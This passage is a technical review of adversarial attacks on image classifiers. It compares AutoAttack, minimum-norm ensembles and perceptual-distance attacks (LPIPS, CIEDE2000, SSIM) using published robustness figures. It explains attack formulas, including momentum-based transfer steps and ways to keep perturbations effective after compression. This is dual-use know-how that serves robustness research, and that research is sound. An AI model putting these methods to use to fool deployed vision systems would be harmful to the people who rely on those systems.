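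AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% against the targeted DLR version. On another, FAB fooled the model on no images, while Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, although the paper that proposed the defence had reported 52.4%. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

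Testing with PGD alone still overstates the robustness of recent ImageNet models, though by less. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 photographs at 4/255. A ResNet-101 kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 rounds of PGD but 42.2% under AutoAttack. For Swin-L, a large transformer, the figures were 63.9% and 62.3%.

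AutoAttack's composition has hardly changed since 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four parts and attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks.

### Targeted searches for untargeted errors

Two of AutoAttack's parts target particular labels, although any wrong label counts as a success. One of them, FAB, does this to reduce computation. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every label's logit at every step, which means 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct label and one target, so the computation per run doesn't grow with the number of labels.

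APGD found more errors when it was targeted. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted version, restarted from five random points, with runs aimed at the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the original photograph. On an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255, robust accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted runs and 27.7% under the targeted ones. Under the L2 norm with a limit of 3, the figures were 30.9% and 28.3%. Targeting did better in 35 of 36 such comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

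A likely explanation is that an untargeted search pursues whichever wrong label currently scores highest. If that search gets stuck, restarts from nearby points may get stuck in the same place, whereas a targeted attack with nine targets searches in nine directions. The comparison also gave the targeted attack nine runs and the untargeted attack five, so extra computation may explain some of the advantage. Extra runs don't guarantee an advantage, however, since on MNIST the targeted version did worse on six of nine models.

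A search that tries nine targets leaves 990 of ImageNet's wrong labels untried. This matters little for an untargeted test, because the attack needs only one wrong label that works for each photograph. A large gap between the results of the two kinds of search would still suggest that the untargeted figure overstates the model's robustness.

### The ImageNet limits and the leading models

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls an untargeted L∞ attack at 4/255 the most common setup for testing ImageNet models. Limits for other norms are less settled. Singh and colleagues use 2 for L2 and 75 for L1, while Scionis and colleagues use 3 and 40. At 224×224, an L2 norm of 3 is a root-mean-square change of about 2/255. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1.

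Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, the standard public ranking of defended models. It runs AutoAttack on 5,000 fixed ImageNet validation photographs. It accepts only deterministic models that have usable gradients and don't run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because defences that break these rules often obstruct the attack without making the model much more robust. The list in its software package includes these results:

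| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The first three rows are the top three entries. MIMIR and MeanSparse are methods for making a network more robust. The best robust accuracy has doubled since 2019, but the newest ImageNet entries date from 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 defended ImageNet models on the leaderboard, with a mean robust accuracy of 46.69%. On unaltered photographs, these models averaged 8.5 percentage points less accuracy than the same architectures with ordinary training.

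First and second place differ by 0.12 percentage points, or six photographs out of 5,000. The choice of photographs makes a bigger difference. Reznik and colleagues took their Swin-L from RobustBench's collection and tested it on a different sample of 1,000 photographs. They report 62.3% for it under AutoAttack, nearly three points above anything in the table.

Each entry is also an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower the listed figure. RobustBench's organisers say they want the best known figure for each model, and they invite others to submit attacks designed for particular defences.

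### Why the smallest perturbation may be the less useful one

Measuring a distance only requires fooling one model once with one exact set of pixel values. An attacker who wants to use the image usually needs it to keep working when conditions change. A website may compress or resize it, or the attacker may have built it on one model to fool another.

Let m be the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's, and let w be the gradient of m with respect to the pixels. If later handling changes the image by a small amount η, m changes to roughly m + w · η. A minimum-norm attack stops with m barely above zero, so almost any η that lowers m restores the correct label. If handling is as likely to lower m as to raise it, the attack will fail about half the time. If m were 5, handling would have to lower it by 5 to restore the correct label.

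The network classified DeepFool's goose, described above, as an albatross by a margin of only 0.06 percentage points. Saving such an image can undo the attack, because it rounds pixel values to whole steps and erases every change smaller than half a step. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 norm of 0.32 on the Inception network is a root-mean-square change of only about 0.16 of a step. An attack should therefore round its result before checking whether it succeeded, as theirs does.

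Small variations in the model have the same effect as small variations in the image. Some defences add random noise to the network's computations, so the boundary shifts slightly from one prediction to the next. Croce and Hein left FAB out of most of their tests on randomised defences because it returns points on or very close to the boundary. They did run it on JEM-0, a CIFAR-10 classifier, where robust accuracy was 66.48% under FAB and 7.19% under APGD with cross-entropy. Randomness had little influence in that model, though, so FAB's poor result may also have other causes.

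A second model's boundary is usually in a different place. Suppose that along one direction the first model changes its label at a distance of 1.0 and the second at 1.3. A minimum-norm attack on the first model stops just past 1.0, so it fails on the second. If the limit is 2.0, an attack that moves the full distance in that direction fools both.

Attacks that researchers design to transfer between models therefore try to raise the loss as far as possible within ε, without trying to keep the perturbation small. In the versions that Tao and colleagues describe, each of T steps moves every colour value by ε/T. A value that moves in the same direction every time ends exactly at the limit. Many of these attacks add momentum, which means that they step according to a running total of past gradients:

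gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + (ε/T) · sign(gₖ₊₁) )

The constant μ sets how much of the past total to keep. Momentum steadies the direction, and Tao and colleagues report that it usually helps examples transfer, while attacks without it often produce less visible changes. Carlini and Wagner instead improve transfer by raising the confidence margin κ.

Researchers can still measure distances for attacks of this kind. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses binary search to find how large ε has to be for an attack to succeed, whether the attack is direct or transfers from another model. But because boundary examples are fragile, the distance to the first model's boundary cannot be treated as the size of perturbation that an attacker needs in practice.

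### Curves that cross

Scionis and colleagues accept that robust accuracy is the right measure but object to measuring it at only one limit. When the robustness curves of two models cross, which model looks better depends on the choice of ε.

When AutoAttack's rankings were recomputed at ten different limits, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under the L∞ norm. For example, one ImageNet model kept 53.9% accuracy at 4/255 while another kept 45.2%, but the second did better at larger limits. On CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places.

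That pair was the only one they observed under L∞ whose order reversed above the standard limit. Most of the changes in rank on ImageNet therefore probably happened below 4/255, where a model's rank depends partly on its accuracy on unaltered photographs. Someone with a good reason to care about 4/255 can ignore those changes. But that reason has to come from the application, and most papers use 4/255 because other papers use it.

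### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

An evaluator has to run AutoAttack again at each limit to draw a whole curve, but needs to run the minimum-norm ensembles of Scionis and colleagues only once. An automatic method builds these ensembles, counting each pass through the model as one query. It starts with no attacks and considers every way of adding queries in blocks of 100, up to 1,000 per run. It picks the addition that most improves the average Attack Optimality Index per extra query, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The method makes its choices using 17 training models, and 13 other models are used for testing.

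The pool includes APGDmin, a version of APGD that adapts its radius as FMN does. It also includes targeted runs against the nine most likely wrong labels, but the method often selected other attacks instead. Under L2, the 4,000-query ensemble has no targeted runs, while the 12,000-query one uses 4,700 queries on them. Under L∞, the 12,000-query ensemble uses only 100 queries on a targeted run and most of the rest on random restarts. Targeting is evidently one of several ways to keep a search from repeating the same failure, and its value depends on what else is in the ensemble.

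The 4,000-query ensemble equalled or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models when measured over the whole curve under L2. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image at its standard L2 limits. The comparison may be slightly unfair to AutoAttack, because Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve by joining ten measured points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve is below one of these lines, the estimate understates AutoAttack's strength.

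A comparison at a single limit avoids that problem. These are the robust accuracies of the five ImageNet test models, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Model | L2 limit 3: AutoAttack | L2 limit 3: 4,000 queries | L2 limit 3: 12,000 queries | L∞ limit 4/255: AutoAttack | L∞ limit 4/255: 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 20.3% | 16.8% | 15.5% | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| I6 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 32.2% | 33.1% |
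| I8 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| I9 | 31.6% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| I10 | 31.4% | 28.9% | 27.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% |

Under L2, the ensembles beat AutoAttack on all five models at AutoAttack's own limit, by up to 4.8 percentage points. An attack that concentrates on one limit is therefore not always the strongest at that limit. Under L∞, AutoAttack is slightly ahead on all five models. Its average lead over all 13 test models, including those for CIFAR-10, is 0.2 points.

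### Ranking defences by the whole curve

Curves are harder to rank than percentages, so Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier. For each photograph, they take the size of the smallest perturbation that the ensemble found against each model, and keep the largest. The frontier is the robustness curve of an imaginary model that resists attacks on each photograph as well as the best real model for that photograph. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

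Take two models and two photographs:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Model Q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Frontier | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The area under each curve equals the mean distance, so P has a DOI of 0.60 / 0.75 = 80% and Q has 67%. But at a limit of 0.35, Q withstands the attack on both photographs and P on only one. P ranks higher because of its great resistance on the second photograph, which doesn't help a defender whose attackers can't go beyond 0.35.

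The same thing happens with real models. At 4/255, model I3 ranks first among the ten ImageNet defences under AutoAttack, with 53.9% against 53.8% for I9. By DOI under L∞, I9 ranks first with 83.9% and I3 fourth with 75.0%. The index doesn't depend on a single ε, but giving equal weight to every ε up to the point where the frontier reaches zero is also a choice.

The DOI is relative to the models in the pool, but this matters less than it does for the attack index. Adding a defence can only raise the frontier, which lowers all the old scores by the same factor and keeps their order. The order can change when an attack is added, because the new attack may find much shorter distances on some models than on others.

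### What each side concedes

A full curve contains the result at every fixed limit, so supporters of fixed limits lose no information by asking for the curve. They do need the distances near their chosen ε to be accurate, and AutoAttack is still marginally more accurate at 4/255.

Scionis and colleagues concede that the area under the curve doesn't show where on the curve a model is strong. They advise anyone choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for the intended use, which is what a threat model specifies. Their pool also has no black-box attack, such as the Square Attack included in AutoAttack, although they say one could be added.

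Researchers who judge attacks by success within a fixed limit and those who judge them by perturbation size already use each other's methods. AutoAttack includes FAB, a minimum-norm attack. The L2 and L∞ ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built rely partly on APGDmin, which they adapted from AutoAttack's fixed-limit search.

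## The view that visible change should be measured directly

Researchers began limiting the norm of a perturbation because they took a small norm to mean that the altered picture looks the same as the original. Critics of the norm also want the two pictures to look the same, but they think the norm is a poor measure of this. The L2 norm squares every change and adds up the results, so it does not depend on where in the picture a change falls, which colour it affects or what pattern the changes form. Shuffling the values of δ at random across the image would leave the norm the same, though a person might see something quite different. The critics therefore want to rank attacks by a measure of visible change.

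### Where the norm and the eye disagree

Moving a photograph one pixel to the left gives every pixel its neighbour's value, and the norm includes all of those differences, even though most people would not notice the shift. If the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring values is 10 of the 255 steps, the shift has an L2 norm of 15.2 at 224×224, about five times the limit of 3 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) makes the same point about slight rotations, and adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see while hardly affecting the norm.

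For example, one perturbation of a 224×224 colour image might brighten every value by 2 steps, while another brightens a 4×4-pixel square by 112 steps.

| Measure | Whole image, 2 steps | 4×4 square, 112 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 150,528 | 48 |
| L2 norm | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Root-mean-square change | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| L∞ norm | 0.008 | 0.44 |

The first makes the picture very slightly brighter. The second turns a patch of dark grey wall with value 100 into a light speck with value 212. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, 2020) likewise describes sparse perturbations with large changes in intensity as noticeable. The L∞ norm separates these two cases, but it is the same whether one value changes by a given amount or all of them do.

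How visible a perturbation is also depends on which colour it changes. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, added random noise of up to 15 steps to the green values of a plain bright-green patch, then added the same noise to the blue values instead. The two perturbations have identical norms, but Zhao and colleagues could see only the noise in the green values.

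### SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows at the same position in the two pictures. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, describe it as a comparison of luminance, contrast and structure on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means more alike. For a window a in the original and the matching window b in the altered image, the formula is

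SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)].

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance and σₐ_b the covariance between the two windows. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale, keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. The image's score is the average over all windows.

Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on what is already in the picture. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps lowers the score to about 0.70 on a blank wall. The same noise lowers it only to 0.99 in foliage whose values have a standard deviation of 40. This fits the common experience that noise is harder to see in textured areas.

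CIEDE2000 measures how different two colours look. The calculation converts each pixel from red, green and blue to lightness L, chroma C (roughly, the strength of the colour) and hue H. It then combines the three differences:

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) ]

The weights S and R come from large studies of human colour vision. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) says that people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely between 1 and 2, and notice it at a glance between 2 and 10. The conversion has to assume a standard screen and white point, because datasets don't record how each photograph was taken.

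The formula compares only two pixels at a time, so Zhao and colleagues score a whole image by taking the L2 norm of all the ΔE values, which they call C₂. This score corrects for colour but, like the ordinary L2 norm, ignores how the changes are arranged across the image.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what a neural network computes from each picture. Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it as follows:

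1. Run both images through a trained classifier, such as AlexNet, and record the outputs of its internal layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of outputs to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its number of positions, and join everything into one long vector φ(x).
4. Take the distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ between the two vectors.

The original LPIPS also weights the outputs to match a set of human judgements. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses such weights, but it sums squared differences without taking a square root and uses a VGG network instead of AlexNet. An LPIPS of 0.2 can therefore mean different things in different papers, just as an L2 norm can when the pixel scale isn't stated.

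None of these measures fully solves the problem of the small mark. With the usual 11×11 windows, the 4×4 square overlaps only 196 of the image's 45,796 windows. Even if all 196 scored zero, the average SSIM would be above 0.99. LPIPS also averages over positions, although each of its features covers a larger area.

### Attacks that minimise colour difference

Zhao and colleagues built two attacks around C₂. PerC-C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack with C₂ in place of the L2 norm. PerC-AL does not need to search for a constant. It takes a step that makes the target label more likely when the image does not fool the model, and a step that reduces C₂ when it does. It rounds the pixels to whole intensity levels after each step and returns the successful image with the smallest colour distance.

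They tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299×299 pixels, each with a chosen target label. Every attack succeeded on every photograph. These are the average results at the largest computing budget they tried:

| Attack | What it minimises | L2 norm | Largest change, in steps | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | L∞ norm | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 norm | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
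| DDN | L2 norm | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-C&W | C₂ | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| PerC-AL | C₂ | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

PerC-AL's L2 norm was 38% larger than DDN's, but its colour distance was 49% smaller. Ranking the attacks by L∞ norm would have nearly reversed their order, putting BIM first even though it had by far the largest colour distance. In the untargeted test, PerC-AL again had a larger norm than DDN (0.51 against 0.32) and a smaller colour distance (26.62 against 46.51).

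These totals are a weak guide to visibility. Dividing by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a root-mean-square colour difference of 0.37 per pixel for DDN and 0.19 for PerC-AL. Both are well below 1, so an observer might see neither perturbation, except where individual pixels changed much more than average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that PerC-AL's advantage may be slight when perturbations are small, but they expect it to matter more for high-confidence examples, which need larger changes. When they required the wrong label's logit to lead by 40, C₂ was 238.37 for DDN and 115.17 for PerC-AL. PerC-AL's larger pixel changes also helped a little with transfer, since its images fooled a second network, VGG-16, 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.7% for DDN's.

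Rony and colleagues later found errors in PerC-AL's code for CIEDE2000, which produced wrong distances and gradients. The colour distances above may therefore be inaccurate, though the L2 norms don't depend on that formula. ALMA, an attack by Rony and colleagues, can minimise any of several distances and adjusts the penalty for failure during a single run. On ImageNet, it reached a median colour distance of 0.63, against 3.42 for PerC-AL. The perceptual distance an attack reaches, like the norm, is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest change that works.

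The choice of perceptual measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the ImageNet comparison from *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022), PerC-AL had a smaller colour distance than Carlini and Wagner's attack (90.62 against 152.51) but changed the coarse, low-frequency content of the images more (1.59 against 0.67). *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses the ordinary distance in the older CIELAB colour space because optimising with the CIEDE2000 formula takes more computation.

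### Attacks limited by LPIPS

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, LPA, from Laidlaw and colleagues works within a fixed limit ε, but the limit applies to LPIPS. It looks for the image x′ that maximises

M(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where M is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one and d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an image that fools the model without exceeding the limit.

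Their other attack, Perceptual PGD, shows more directly why the pixel norm can grow. Let J be the matrix that describes how φ responds to small pixel changes. The attack chooses each step δ to raise M as much as possible while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ below a set limit, so the step points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇M. This limit allows large pixel changes only in directions that barely affect the network's features.

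Laidlaw and colleagues argue that one LPIPS limit can cover many kinds of attack. They measured examples from five kinds of attack, including ones that recolour an image or shift its pixels slightly. The L2 and L∞ distances varied greatly between kinds, while the LPIPS distances were similar. LPIPS also correlated more closely than the L2 norm with how often people noticed the changes.

They then trained networks on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes, and measured accuracy under each attack:

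| Training | L∞ attack | L2 attack | Pixel-shifting attack | Recolouring attack | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L∞ | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS-limited attacks | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 2.4% |

Training with an LPIPS limit somewhat reduced accuracy under the two norm-based attacks but increased it much more under the others. The model correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five ordinary attacks, including one based on JPEG compression that the table omits, compared with 12.3% for the best norm-trained model. This is good evidence that LPIPS covers changes that norms miss, even though LPA still succeeded against the new model almost every time.

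LPA limits the LPIPS distance but doesn't minimize it. Rony and colleagues added a binary search over the limit and got a median distance of 0.058 on ImageNet, while ALMA got 0.011. Wang and colleagues instead put LPIPS into Carlini and Wagner's objective. They describe the resulting perturbations as much larger than those of the L2 attack but still invisible, often resembling a change in lighting. They support this with pictures but don't report the norms, so the increase can't be compared with the 38% for PerC-AL.

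### Fooling the measure

Replacing the norm with LPIPS means using one neural network to measure an attack on another, and the measuring network may have the same weakness as the one under attack. *R-LPIPS* (2023) tests this by searching for perturbations that make LPIPS as large as possible while changing no value by more than 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or about 13 of 255 steps. On ImageNet-100, LPIPS gave large distances to pictures with the same content as the originals. R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained to resist such attacks, gave the same pictures small distances. The evidence would be stronger with a lower limit, because a person may be able to see a change of 13 steps.

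That test makes LPIPS overstate the change. Understating it would be worse for ranking attacks, because an attack could then score well with an obvious perturbation. This can happen without any deliberate attack on the measure. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) changes the brightness of images by a factor of 0.5, where 1 leaves the image unchanged. One sample image was visibly much worse, yet its LPIPS was only 0.127. If the factor halves every pixel value, the L2 norm of the change would be about 97 for a typical 224×224 photograph, so here the norm reflects the visible change better than LPIPS does.

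An attack that minimises a perceptual measure will tend to make visible changes that the measure misses, because they do not increase the measured size of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they put SSIM into Carlini and Wagner's attack. The perturbed images had noise along all four sides, probably because pixels near the edge fall within fewer windows and so count for less. SSIM does not use a neural network, so the problem is not limited to learned measures.

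Supporters of perceptual measures can answer that an imperfect measure may still be better than a norm, and the results from Laidlaw and colleagues support them. Their case is strongest when the attack did not optimise the measure used to evaluate it. An attack that minimises LPIPS should be evaluated in some other way, preferably by people.

### How recent papers word their claims

Some recent papers report perceptual distances without claiming that nobody can see the change. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a set of 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They report these averages for three L∞ limits:

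| L∞ limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues explicitly decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible. They treat a lower LPIPS as evidence of lower measured distortion and describe the two larger settings as "bounded, worst-case perturbations".

By contrast, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) calls one version of its attack "reasonably imperceptible" at an LPIPS of about 0.24, the same as RAID's middle setting. But the attack's SSIM was about 0.96, compared with 0.63 for RAID. A reader who saw only the LPIPS figures would think the two sets of images were equally distorted. The paper also reports that JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS than the attack despite leaving significant artefacts.

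### Attackers who have no need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues went further in 2018, arguing that many real attackers have no reason to hide their changes. If so, the visibility of a change often doesn't matter, however well it is measured.

Borji makes a similar case using traffic signs. An obvious alteration to a sign can still mislead a self-driving car if nobody reports it in time. Similarly, no person looks at each face in an automated system that checks millions of them. Borji would therefore count as adversarial any misleading change that leaves the correct answer the same, including visible stickers, rotations and blur. Under that definition, an attack with a large norm and an obvious pattern can be just as serious as an invisible one.

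Visibility matters when someone inspects the image. Zhao and colleagues mention attackers who put altered pictures into training data that people label by hand, and users who alter their own photographs to protect their privacy but still want them to look good. A person who checks images for tampering might notice a small change, but someone sharing a holiday photograph may accept a visible one if it looks natural.

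Defenders of the norm can still justify measuring it if they give up the claim about visibility. If no colour value changes by more than one step, the photograph shows the same object, and a model that changes its answer has made a mistake whether or not any attacker would use it. The norm measures how stable the model's answer is near ordinary photographs. This argument works best for very small perturbations and covers only stability against changes in pixel values. The ImageNet-100 model trained against L∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under those attacks, but only 4.6% when the attacker moved pixels slightly out of position.

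## How much more a chosen label costs than any wrong label

On ordinary ImageNet networks, the perturbation an attack needs to reach a randomly chosen label usually has two to three times the L2 norm of the one it needs to reach the easiest wrong label. The ratio depends on the network, how the attacker picks the label and how long the attack searches.

### The geometry of a chosen label

The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the 999 targeted minima, so how far it falls below their average depends on how much they vary.

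Suppose a network has only three wrong labels, A, B and C, and its logits change in exact proportion to the pixel changes. The distance to each wrong label's boundary is then the gap between the correct label's logit and that label's logit, divided by the length of the gap's gradient. DeepFool uses this same distance.

| Wrong label | Logit gap | Gradient length | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
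| B | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

An untargeted attack needs a perturbation of size 0.5. An attack targeting a randomly drawn label needs 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, which averages 1.0, or twice the untargeted size.

These distances assume that the three gradients are at right angles. Moving the image towards C then closes C's gap without changing the other two, so C takes the lead as soon as it catches up with the correct label. If the gradients for A and C instead point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, a step of 1.5 towards C also raises A from 2 behind the correct label to 2.8 ahead of it, and the model outputs A. The attacker has to raise C while keeping A from overtaking it, and the shortest perturbation that does both has a length of 1.90. The shortest untargeted perturbation still has a length of 0.5, because any wrong label, including A, counts as a success.

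### Carlini and Wagner's norms by target

Carlini and Wagner measured this cost in 2016 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. They built a separate attack for each of three norms, and all three attacks reached every target. The average sizes were:

| Norm | Untargeted | Random label | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
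| L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Forcing a randomly chosen label took a perturbation three times as large in L2 norm as causing any wrong label, and forcing the least likely label took one about seven times as large. All of these perturbations were small. At 299×299 pixels, an L2 norm of 2.22 is a root-mean-square change of about 1.1 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

The ratio between the last column and the first is about 2.5 under L∞, 7 under L2 and 108 under L0. Rounding probably explains part of the low L∞ ratio. Carlini and Wagner rounded pixels to whole steps, so no perturbation could have an L∞ norm below 1/255, or about 0.004, and the untargeted attack had already reached that minimum. Under L0, an attacker would naturally change the most influential pixels first. Each further reduction in the logit gap then takes more pixels than the one before, which may be why reaching distant labels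 requires changing so many more pixels.

This table keeps the original paper's column headings, but the paper's text describes the first and last columns as the easiest and hardest of 100 random labels, the shortcut mentioned earlier. A random sample of 100 includes the easiest of the 999 labels about one time in ten, and the easiest label in the sample ranks about tenth among all 999 on average. If the text is right, the true untargeted norm was probably below 0.32, and a random label needed a perturbation more than three times as large.

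The spread was narrower on CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong labels per image. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 norms were 0.17 for the easiest label, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. A longer list of labels is more likely to include very near and very distant ones, though the two experiments also differed in image size and network.

### The CLEVER figures

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on three ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs and 1,000 optimiser steps. They chose each target before the attack. The runner-up target is the wrong label with the highest probability on the original photograph.

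| Network | Runner-up | Random label | Least likely | Random ÷ runner-up | Least likely ÷ runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.628 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Weng and colleagues did not run untargeted attacks on ImageNet, so the runner-up label has to serve as a proxy for the easiest one. Their results on eight smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks support this, since the average untargeted norm on each network was within about 5% of the norm for the runner-up. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels, however, so the runner-up is less certain to be the nearest, and the true ratios may be somewhat higher.

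Weng and colleagues were mainly interested in a robustness score called CLEVER, which estimates the distance to a label without running an attack. If a label's logit trails by g, and moving near the photograph closes that gap by at most L per unit of distance, the gap can't close within a distance of g/L. L is the greatest length of the gap's gradient anywhere nearby. In the example above, if B's gradient grew from 3 to 6 somewhere near the photograph, the guaranteed distance would fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

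Nobody can check every nearby point, so CLEVER estimates L from a sample:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the photograph and compute the gradient's length at each.
2. Keep the largest length.
3. Repeat this 500 times, and fit an extreme-value distribution to the 500 maxima to estimate the largest length overall.
4. Divide the logit gap by that estimate.

The untargeted score is the smallest of the scores for all the wrong labels.

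On ResNet-50, the average CLEVER scores were 0.134 for the runner-up, 0.299 for a random label and 0.357 for the least likely label. By this estimate, a random label is 2.2 times as far away as the runner-up, compared with 3.1 times when measured by the attack. Since CLEVER doesn't depend on an optimiser reaching a difficult label, most of the extra distance probably comes from the network itself. The scores are only estimates, though. On Inception-v3 with the least likely target, the score was larger than the norm of a successful attack for 25% of the photographs, which is impossible for a true lower bound.

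### Why the ratios differ

The results differ most for the hardest targets. Carlini and Wagner found that these required perturbations 2.3 times as large as random labels did, while Weng and colleagues found that the least likely label required perturbations only 6% to 39% larger than a random one did.

The rule for choosing the label probably explains much of this. The least likely label has the largest logit gap, but it may also have a long gradient. If C's gradient in the example had a length of 12 instead of 4, C would still be the least likely label, but its distance would be 0.5, the same as A's. The hardest of 100 labels is the one for which the attack returned the largest norm, so this rule always picks a distant label, but it also favours labels for which the optimiser happened to do badly.

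Another comparison fits this explanation. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet models with both random and least likely targets. They fitted lines relating the perturbation's L2 norm to a model's accuracy. For AlexNet, those lines imply that the norm was roughly a fifth larger for the least likely label than for a random one.

On Inception v3, the average norm for a random label was 0.96 in Carlini and Wagner's test but 0.595 in the CLEVER experiments of Weng and colleagues. The choice of label does not explain the difference, because both figures are for random labels. The 1,000-step limit in the CLEVER experiments is also an unlikely reason, because a short search tends to leave a larger norm. Different photographs or differently trained copies of the network may be responsible. A sample of 100 photographs is also small, given how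 much distances vary between photographs.

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, DDN's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.32 without a target and 0.82 with one, a ratio of 2.6. Several experiments thus give a factor of roughly two to three for a random label. The factor of seven depends on an unusual way of choosing the target, so applying it to least likely labels in general would be a mistake.

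### An L∞ attack that costs about the same for every target

Weng and colleagues also ran BIM, the fixed-limit attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps, which they call I-FGSM. Its average L2 norms hardly depended on the target:

| Network | Runner-up | Random label | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 2.41 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.07 | 2.26 | 2.24 |
| MobileNet | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.20 |

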